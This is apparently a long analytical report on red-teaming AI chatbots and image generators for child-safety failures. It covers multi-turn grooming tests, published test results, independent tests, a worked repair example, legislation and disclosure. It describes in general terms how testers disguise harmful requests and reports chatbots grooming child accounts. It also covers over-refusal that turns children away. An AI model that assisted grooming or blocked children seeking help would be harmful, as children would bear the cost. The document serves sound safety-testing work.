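In the simplest test, a tester sends one message and grades the reply. This works for openly harmful requests, but grooming is gradual, and requests for help with it can be too. A user may begin with reasonable questions about talking to teenagers and reveal his purpose ten messages later. The Technology Coalition therefore recommends testing interactions with several steps, and warns that fixed prompts alone may miss new threats.

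Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how the company automates long test conversations. Policy experts write a persona, objectives and tactics for a simulated user, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. This makes long tests easy to repeat, but a model trained to avoid abusive content may play an offender unconvincingly. Human testers can look for approaches that the policy experts missed, though the Technology Coalition notes that manual testing generally isn't meant to produce representative rates.

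Testers also vary the reason a user gives, such as by presenting the same harmful request as fiction, research or child protection. They should pair each version with a genuine request of the same kind. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing all fiction about abuse. A novelist may need a scene in which a coach wins a boy's trust, but not messages ready to send to a real boy.

Anthropic runs its single-message tests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. A combined score can hide poor performance in one language. If the tests are split equally among the seven languages and all the failures are in one, an overall failure rate of 0.1% means a rate of 0.7% in that language. Translating English prompts isn't enough, because teenagers use slang and switch languages mid-sentence.

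#### Accounts presented as minors

To test how a product treats children, adult testers can use accounts registered to a fictional 14-year-old. They should also try an account with no stated age whose user mentions a school year, and an adult account whose user later admits to being 13.

These variations matter because some protections apply only once the system has recognised that the user is a child. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Suppose a system recognises 80% of children and responds appropriately to 97% of their difficult messages, but mistakes the other 20% for adults and responds appropriately to only 70% of theirs. The overall rate is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 92%, but a test that switches the protections on by hand would report 97%.

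#### Memory and voice

A chatbot with memory can resume a romantic role play the next day, or fail to retain the age a user gave last week. Testers can spread one scenario over several sessions and repeat it with memory switched off. OpenAI reports testing "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, on self-harm and violence. The same kind of test would suit grooming, because each conversation may look harmless on its own.

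In voice conversations, a reply can sound flirtatious even if its words are neutral, so graders need to listen to the recordings as well as read the transcripts. A user may also sound like a child when her account lists her as an adult. Adult testers can't imitate a child's voice reliably, and recruiting real children would expose them to the behaviour the testers are looking for. Synthetic children's voices are a possible substitute, provided the testers check that the system recognises them as young.

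#### Extortion across features

Extortion tests should cover both text and image features. Kale and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of young Australians in which 41% of sexual extortion victims said the blackmail material was digitally manipulated. A chatbot that refuses to write a threat could still help an offender by editing the photograph. Testers can check the two steps separately, using a consenting adult's picture or with the image generator disconnected.

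### Grading abuse, education and requests for help

A grader that searches for sexual words will flag a survivor describing her abuse and miss a chatbot that tells a lonely 12-year-old to keep their relationship secret. The grader needs the whole conversation and a separate rubric for each type of failure.

For adult misuse, the grader should mainly judge what the reply enables the user to do. A reply that explains to a parent how groomers build trust is educational, but one that adapts the same ideas to a particular child assists grooming. For a child user, the grader should check whether the chatbot started or continued a romance, asked for secrecy, or discouraged the child from telling an adult.

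Whether a reply is harmful is sometimes disputable. Anthropic found that in some long conversations its model accepted an academic or protective framing and gave specific detail about grooming tactics. The company argues that protective literature contains the same detail, so the replies wouldn't meaningfully help an offender. This is persuasive for general explanations, but a model, unlike a leaflet, can answer follow-up questions about a particular child. Recording whether each reply was general or tailored would show how far the argument applies.

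Test results also depend on the policy behind the rubric. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta standards document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages. Graders who applied those standards correctly would have passed conversations that most parents would consider failures.

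A policy can also be too restrictive. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* includes a commitment to treat teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults. By that standard, refusing to answer a 15-year-old's question about contraception is a failure, but a test that counts only harmful replies would not detect it.

### What the developers' results measure

Anthropic publishes separate results for the model on its own and for claude.ai, its consumer service, where the model also receives a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message). "API" in the table refers to the programming interface that other companies use to build products, tested here without a system prompt.

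| Child-safety result | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests, API | 99.90% | 100% | 99.95% | 100% |
| The same, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% | 99.89% | 100% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately, API | 84% (± 6) | 86% (± 4) | 88% (± 3) | 88% (± 5) |
| The same, claude.ai | 100% | 99% (± 2) | 96% (± 2) | 98% (± 2) |
| False refusals of single harmless requests, API | 0% | 0.15% | 0.63% | 0% |
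| The same, claude.ai | 0.17% | 0.19% | 1.35% | 0.45% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 failed on about 0.1% of single requests but 16% of long conversations. A developer that published only the single-request score would have missed most of the problem. However, the two tests use different scenarios and grading rules, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much more dangerous long conversations are.

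Anthropic doesn't give the number of child-safety conversations. If the 6-point margin of error is at the usual 95% level and the conversations are independent, there were about 140. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on 140 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about 2%. The uncertainty is probably larger, since one specification can generate several similar conversations.

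The system prompt seems to account for much of the difference between 84% and 100%. According to Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company found room for improvement in some areas of child safety and largely dealt with it in a similar way, by updating claude.ai's system prompt. Updating a system prompt is quick, but it doesn't automatically protect another company's companion app that uses the same model. Anthropic encourages API customers to write their own protective instructions. It also tested the model without production safeguards such as real-time monitoring, so 16% isn't the failure rate of a fully protected product.

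These figures provide little information about children as users, because Claude.ai is open only to adults and the card gives no separate score for conversations with a child. A combined child-safety score also does not distinguish one kind of misuse from another. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had merged its tests of grooming and sexualisation into one evaluation, so a model could improve on one and get worse on the other without any change in the total.

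#### OpenAI's difficult cases

OpenAI reports lower scores on single replies, but its test is deliberately harder. *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company built the test from difficult examples of real use that its existing models handled poorly. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policy, measured without the product's outer safeguards. The company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

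In the category for sexual content involving minors, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.9%, its May update 99.1%, its June update 93.9%, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 92.2%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the June and August versions. The earlier changes were larger, with failures falling from 17.1% to 0.9% in May and then rising to 6.1% in June. Some of that may be chance, since OpenAI doesn't give sample sizes.

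OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The score for sexual content involving minors also improved, from 90.6% to 95.9%, as did the score for exploitative sexual content, from 78.5% to 91.0%. The difference between the 95.9% and the 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that the models got worse, because OpenAI says that changes in its tests and graders make most scores from different cards incomparable.

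In August 2026, OpenAI added tests against its stricter rules for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.1% on sexual content and 92.1% on emotional reliance (users becoming dependent on the chatbot), compared with 96.2% and 93.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls the sexual-content result a gain but also says it observed no statistically significant differences. A month later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, with under-18 protections switched on, had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teen categories.

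A separate test simulates long, adversarial conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but not grooming. For this test, OpenAI reports the share of messages that pass, whereas Anthropic reports the share of whole conversations. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages passed. If failures were independent, only about 45% of 20-reply conversations would have none (0.961²⁰). Real failures probably cluster, which would make that share higher. Even so, a 96% pass rate for messages may be worse than an 84% pass rate for conversations.

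Google has published less. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro says the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, but gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

### Independent tests

Companion chatbots add invented personalities and continuing relationships to the underlying model, so a developer's test of the model alone can't show how they treat children. In 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them, about six an hour, as grooming or sexual exploitation.

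This is strong evidence that a child's account could easily reach such behaviour. It doesn't measure how often ordinary children encountered it, because the researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations. The total also depends on how they divided a conversation into "interactions". The groups were also campaigning for tighter rules. Another team could test these objections by using the same characters and having the transcripts scored by graders who don't know who collected them.

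Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. If the company keeps the characters as they are for adults, a child's safety depends on whether the service recognises that she is a child, so a red team now needs to attack the way the service identifies children.

KORA, an independent benchmark, covers more models and a wider range of harms. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results for models from nine providers across 25 risk categories. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. This average doesn't show how often models failed on grooming or sexual role play. It also describes general-purpose models, which may behave differently once a company gives them a companion's personality. Still, it suggests that a model with near-perfect scores on its developer's own requests may do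 worse on scenarios written by someone else.

### A repair that turns children away

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot for homework and casual conversation. The red team builds its test around a message suggesting that a child keep their chats with an adult private. In 300 conversations, testers play adults who want help writing to a child and reveal the child's age only gradually. In another 100, they play children who have received such a message and want to know what to do. Child-protection specialists write the children's scenarios and decide what a good answer should contain.

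The chatbot helps the adult in 24 of the 300 conversations and turns the child away in 2 of the 100. The red team reports both results, with the point in each conversation where the chatbot should have detected the danger, and a red-teaming exercise can end with that report.

In a purple-team exercise, the blue team now tries to fix the chatbot by blocking every conversation that mentions an adult, a child and a secret. The testers write new conversations for 300 adults and 100 children. The chatbot helps only 3 of the adults, but it also turns away 71 of the children, because a child has to mention the adult and the secret to explain what is wrong.

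The two sides read the failures together. They then train the chatbot instead to consider what the user wants to do with the message, and to give a child who asks for help a calm answer that points her to a trusted adult and a helpline. Then they test it on another new set.

| | Before repair | Blocking by topic | Judging the user's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults the chatbot helped | 24 of 300 (8%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
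| Children the chatbot turned away | 2 of 100 (2%) | 71 of 100 (71%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |

If the team looked only at adult misuse, it would probably choose to block by topic. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two repairs overlap (0.3% to 2.9% and 0.9% to 4.3%), so the test can't establish which stops more offenders. The test does clearly show that blocking by topic fails more children.

The specialists then read the 97 answers the chatbot did give. In nine, it pressed the child for details of what the adult had said, which it should leave to people trained to ask. If the team had only counted refusals, it would have scored all nine as successes. The team makes another repair and tests again, this time adding parents, teachers, survivors and novelists to make sure the chatbot still helps them.

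The red team should also pose as a child, since an offender could do so to learn what makes the chatbot suspicious. A good answer to a frightened child is mostly about whom to tell, so it contains little that would help an offender. The risk is greater when someone claims to be a teacher and asks for a detailed account of how groomers work. The company may reasonably give that person less detail than it would if it could verify the claim.

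### Rules on testing and audit

U.S. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *SAFE KIDS Act* in 2026. The bill would require some of this testing. It doesn't appear to have become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require a provider to assess risks to children before making a chatbot available to them, before releasing a materially different version or feature, and once a year after launch. The provider would also have to put reasonable safeguards in place before launch. An independent auditor would test the chatbot every year through controlled accounts, without using any real child's messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would set standards for red teaming in these audits.

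The red-teaming standards apply to the yearly audit, but the assessment before launch doesn't expressly have to include an attack on the system. A company could therefore release a chatbot after only a written review, and children could use it for months before an auditor attacked it.

The rules on auditors may also be hard to apply. An auditor can't have received money from a chatbot provider in the previous three years, or receive any during the audit, yet the provider must pay for the audit. Read literally, these rules could stop an auditor from being paid for the work, and would disqualify Thorn and other specialists that sell red teaming to AI companies. The FTC could perhaps collect the fees and pay the auditors itself, but the bill doesn't provide for this.

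Penalties would run to $1,000 per user for each failure to maintain a required safeguard, and $10,000 for a wilful breach of the ban on sexually exploiting children. Penalties this large might lead companies to block whole topics. The bill reduces that pressure slightly by excluding educational and healthcare content from its definition of sexually explicit conduct. It doesn't require auditors to count the children a chatbot wrongly refuses to help, though the FTC could add this to its standards. It also doesn't give auditors a safe harbour, which they would need if a chatbot they were testing could also produce images.

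California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't require an independent audit of those measures. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The order doesn't require the companies to do any testing.

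## What developers publish and what it can show

Few outsiders can lawfully test an image generator for the worst harms, so most depend on what its developer publishes. They usually look to the system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies have also promised to test for CSAM and report on their progress.

### An audit of 14 generators

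Kale and colleagues looked for the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators picked from popular leaderboards. They recorded whether each card reported any test concerning children, explicit sexual content in general, or CSAM.

| What the public record included | Generators (out of 14) |
|---|---|
| A card | 9 |
| A test concerning explicit sexual content | 3 |
| A test concerning children | 2 |
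| A test concerning CSAM | 2 |

Only three generators had cards that reported any of these tests, and OpenAI made all three. The cards for its video models Sora and Sora 2 covered all three subjects, while the card for DALL-E 3, an older image model, covered only explicit content. Five generators had no card, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, the xAI model in the Canadian privacy commissioner's investigation.

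Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation doesn't prove that safeguards are missing. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, for example, reported none of these tests. But Google says it tests every model for child safety before release, as far as the law allows, according to *Safety by Design*, a progress report from Thorn (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). Google may well have run the tests on these two models, but readers couldn't have learned that from the cards.

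A mark in the audit doesn't show that a test was good, either. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the sections on red teaming and safety evaluations both start on page 5 and together fill less than two pages.

The choice of models also limits the audit. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, and offenders are unlikely to write cards for the versions they fine-tune. Much of the problem would therefore remain undocumented even if all 14 generators had excellent cards.

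### What a newer card adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) is more informative because it gives failure rates. OpenAI sent prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the whole system and recorded how often such an image would have reached the user. In the sexual category, the rate was 0.52% of prompts with one version of the new model, 1.04% with another, and 2.07% with the older Images 2.0.

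OpenAI notes that none of the differences in these failure rates was statistically significant, even though the old model failed up to four times as often as the new versions. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages in the sexual category all fit one, two and four failures out of 193. A multiple of 193 would also fit. If there were 193 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 2.9% for the better new version and from 0.8% to 5.2% for the old model.

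The card adds more to the public record on explicit content than on child safety. OpenAI says it filters sexual content involving minors out of its training data and runs several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but it gives no results for them. It also combines requests refused before generation with images blocked afterwards, so readers can't tell how much each safeguard blocked. OpenAI doesn't report a false refusal rate.

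OpenAI has continued to publish cards. Its *Deployment safety* lists one for Images 2.6 and one for a classifier that detects CSAM in images. But OpenAI already had the best record in the audit, so its newer cards don't show that other makers of image and video generators have become more open.

### What companies promised Thorn

In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human persuaded 11 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to commit to their Safety by Design principles. The companies promised "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of their models throughout development, within the law. The tests were to cover CSAM and other material that sexualises or exploits children, including grooming text. The companies also promised to use the findings in training and development.

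That comes close to promising purple teaming, but a company that signed only the principles didn't expressly promise to attack the repaired model. Thorn recommends a retest after each round, but this is one of the more detailed measures that companies could choose whether to adopt.

Companies made a weaker promise about publication, saying they would "endeavor" to provide information about their models, including a section on child safety. They also agreed to report their progress regularly. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, the organisers recommended a report every three months, but some companies agreed to only one a year. Thorn (2025) has since moved all participants to annual reports.

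### What the progress reports show

The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Six of the companies that develop their own models described their red teaming to Thorn:

| Company | What it reported | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Wrote over 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024 | How many responses were harmful |
| Anthropic | Tested 100% of its models and passed the findings to its training and safeguards teams | How many attempts it made or how many succeeded |
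| Meta | Tested for "CSAM-adjacent" violations and addressed problems, partly by fine-tuning | The scale or results of the tests |
| OpenAI | Used red teaming as one of several measures across text, image, audio and video | The scale or results of the tests |
| Mistral AI | Ran automated tests and internal red teaming, but had no comprehensive external red teaming yet | How many attempts succeeded, or what safeguards its image supplier had |
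| Metaphysic | Held two trial exercises, but had no regular red teaming yet | What the trials found |

Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred readers to their existing public reports instead. The other two companies had no models of their own to test.

Google tested extensively, but its figures don't show whether it found seven harmful responses or 70,000. Anthropic's 100% is the share of its models that it tested and doesn't measure how they performed. It also covers only text output, because Anthropic released no model that produced images, video or audio in that period.

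The report can make the most open companies look the worst, because Portnoff and Simpson list unfinished work only for companies that agreed to that analysis. They published their red-teaming analysis for just four companies, none of them among the largest. The only shortfall they found was at Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios and lets only its own employees use its models directly. A reader comparing companies by their listed shortfalls would rank Metaphysic below several that hadn't agreed to the same analysis.

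Some disclosures were more useful. One platform that hosts other developers' models admitted that it didn't assess uploads for the ability to make CSAM before people could download them. It had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce CSAM or related material, and restored 15 of them with added safeguards. This disclosure describes a specific weakness that another company could learn from.

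Thorn did not verify any of this information. Its summary of the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025), nevertheless treats the results as evidence that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The results include hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to make harmful content. They show that the filters stopped a great deal, but a filter's effectiveness also depends on how many attempts it misses. A filter that blocks 300,000 attempts is much more effective if it misses 3,000 than if it misses 300,000.

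According to the same summary, outside assessments can reveal companies' blind spots. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (August 2026) doesn't mention a second annual report.

### Why a count of failures misleads

Even when a company publishes its failures, the total can mislead if the number of attempts is missing. The Technology Coalition gives the example of a test that produces 500 harmful outputs. The attack success rate is 50% if testers made 1,000 attempts, but 0.005% if they made ten million.

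The number of failures found can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts one year and finds 20 failures. The next year it hires better testers, who make 20,000 attempts and find 100. A newspaper could truthfully report five times as many failures, although the failure rate has fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

Knowing the number of attempts helps, but it isn't enough, because weak or repetitive attempts can lower the failure rate. It also matters whether the 500 failures came from 500 different weaknesses or from one that a program exploited 500 times, because the blue team might fix a single weakness in a day.

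The Technology Coalition argues that penalising high counts discourages good testing, since the easiest way for a company to lower its count is to test less.

One reason to be suspicious of this argument is that the Technology Coalition represents technology companies, which would all benefit if nobody held their failures against them. The Coalition asks outsiders to judge the quality of the testing instead, including whether the tests reflect what offenders do, but usually only the company has the information needed to judge that. A company could therefore accept the argument and describe its testing as rigorous without publishing anything that anyone could check.

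The arithmetic is correct regardless of who presents it. The claim about incentives is plausible, but the Technology Coalition gives no example of a company that cut back its testing after bad publicity. The nearest evidence comes from interviews by Ren and colleagues, in which testers said managers wanted the blue team to win. Those managers were worried about delays and expensive repairs, so some of the pressure to find less would exist even if companies published nothing.

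But the argument supports publishing more. The Technology Coalition itself wants companies to explain what they tested, how and why, and what they changed. It also tells readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. That limit applies equally to flattering results, such as a low count reported without the number of attempts.

If every company had to publish its test attempts alongside its failures, a company that tested less in order to find less would reveal this. Regulators could also penalise companies for releasing a model with a known, unrepaired serious failure, instead of for finding failures. They would also need to require a minimum amount of testing, or a company could avoid the penalty by not looking for failures.

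### What a useful record would contain

A red-team report should let readers judge an attack, while a purple-team record should let them judge a repair. The purple-team record therefore needs more information:

| | Red-team report | Purple-team record |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | The version, features and safeguards tested | The same details for each repaired version |
| **Testers** | Who they were, who paid them and how long they had | Also, which testers helped to design the repairs |
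| **Results** | Attempts and failures for each type of harm | Failure rates before and after, using attacks the blue team hadn't seen |
| **Grading** | What counted as a failure and how often the grader made mistakes | Evidence that graders judged both versions by the same standard |
| **Harmless requests** | Useful, but not essential | False refusals before and after |
| **Outcome** | How the developer responded to serious failures | What each repair changed, what still fails and who approved the release |

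The Images 2.5 card partly meets this standard for a purple-team record. OpenAI compared the old and new systems on the same prompts and disclosed which differences were statistically significant. But it doesn't say whether the people who improved the safeguards had already seen those prompts, which would weaken the comparison.

For CSAM, both kinds of document should also state which tests used lawful stand-ins.

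### Could publication help offenders?

A public record of weak safeguards could help offenders choose a model. Kale and colleagues raise this problem about model cards in general, and it also applies to their own audit, since a list of undocumented models might interest an offender. The hosting platform that took part in Safety by Design was considering asking developers to confirm that they had cleaned their training data, but worried that the answers would guide offenders towards models without proper safeguards.

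How much a published test result helps an offender depends on how detailed it is. A working prompt would let him repeat the attack immediately, and the public doesn't need it to judge the test. He would learn little from an overall failure rate of 2% that he couldn't learn by trying the service himself, although a ranking of several services might save him time. Naming a language or feature in which the safeguards are weak would help him less than a prompt but more than an overall rate, so a company should usually fix the weakness before describing it.

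Delaying publication works well for a closed service because the company can replace the weak version first, but it works badly for an open release because copies of the weak version stay on people's computers. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in an open model could privately tell its developer, hosting platforms and hotlines how the attack works, and publish only that the version failed a child-safety test. That would still point some offenders to the model. But Kale and colleagues note that offenders already work together to get round safeguards, so silence might mainly keep the information from companies about to build the model into their products.

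On balance, the risk justifies withholding attack methods, but not the number of attempts, the failure rates or the results of fixes. Publishing also helps even if few people read the card, because writing about child-safety measures gives developers a reason to check them. Kale and colleagues add that disclosure works only if release depends on having the safeguards, which it currently doesn't.

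Compulsory disclosure wouldn't guarantee useful information. Kale and colleagues warn that companies may give vague answers unless the law sets clear standards, but very specific requirements could soon become outdated. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping a few basic reporting items fixed, such as attempts, failures and false refusals, and updating the list of attacks more often.

### Who could check the results

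The simplest option is for a company to hire outside testers, but it may still control what the public learns. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this arrangement at Google DeepMind. DeepMind pays the testers, who choose their own methods, and its own experts then rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. Letting testers publish their own summary, after a check for dangerous detail, would give readers an account the company didn't write.

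Outsiders can also test a product without the company's help once it is public. For *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, published after Sora 2's release, researchers for the campaign group Ekō used teen accounts to make videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm. Sora 2 was one of only two models whose cards covered every subject in the audit by Kale and colleagues, so a relatively full card does not guarantee a safe product. Ekō's examples show that these failures were possible, but not how common they were.

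Outsiders can't lawfully look for CSAM in the same way. Direct checks would need authorised testers, and neither American federal law nor British law yet gives them a working defence. Thorn wants companies and public bodies to form partnerships that would make such testing lawful and safe.

Outside checks of the filters are easier to arrange. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A hotline could measure the tool's miss rate on confirmed images and publish it.

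Auditors could examine whole systems more consistently if they had a shared standard, and Thorn says technical standards make third-party audits possible. Thorn has led work on a standard at the IEEE, a technical standards body. The IEEE working group voted in September 2025 to put its draft to a ballot. Thorn has also produced a safety protocol with the UK's AI Security Institute.

Even with a standard, auditors would need better methods and access. Kale and colleagues write that most assessments examine a single model and that methods for assessing complex systems are lacking. Companies may also have little incentive to give auditors access. An audit that checks only whether a company has a red-teaming procedure would be easier to arrange, but it wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

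Kale and colleagues suggest a check that would rely less on developers' own accounts. Investigators would trace AI-generated abuse material found in circulation back to the models that made it, as an indirect measure of how well those models' safeguards work. Several platforms would need to share data, and offenders often remove the metadata and watermarks that identify an image's source. Thorn says almost no open-source releases include such markers. The method also detects a failure only after someone has made the image. And a popular generator might turn up more often than an obscure one with worse safeguards, so investigators would need to know how many people use each model before comparing the counts.
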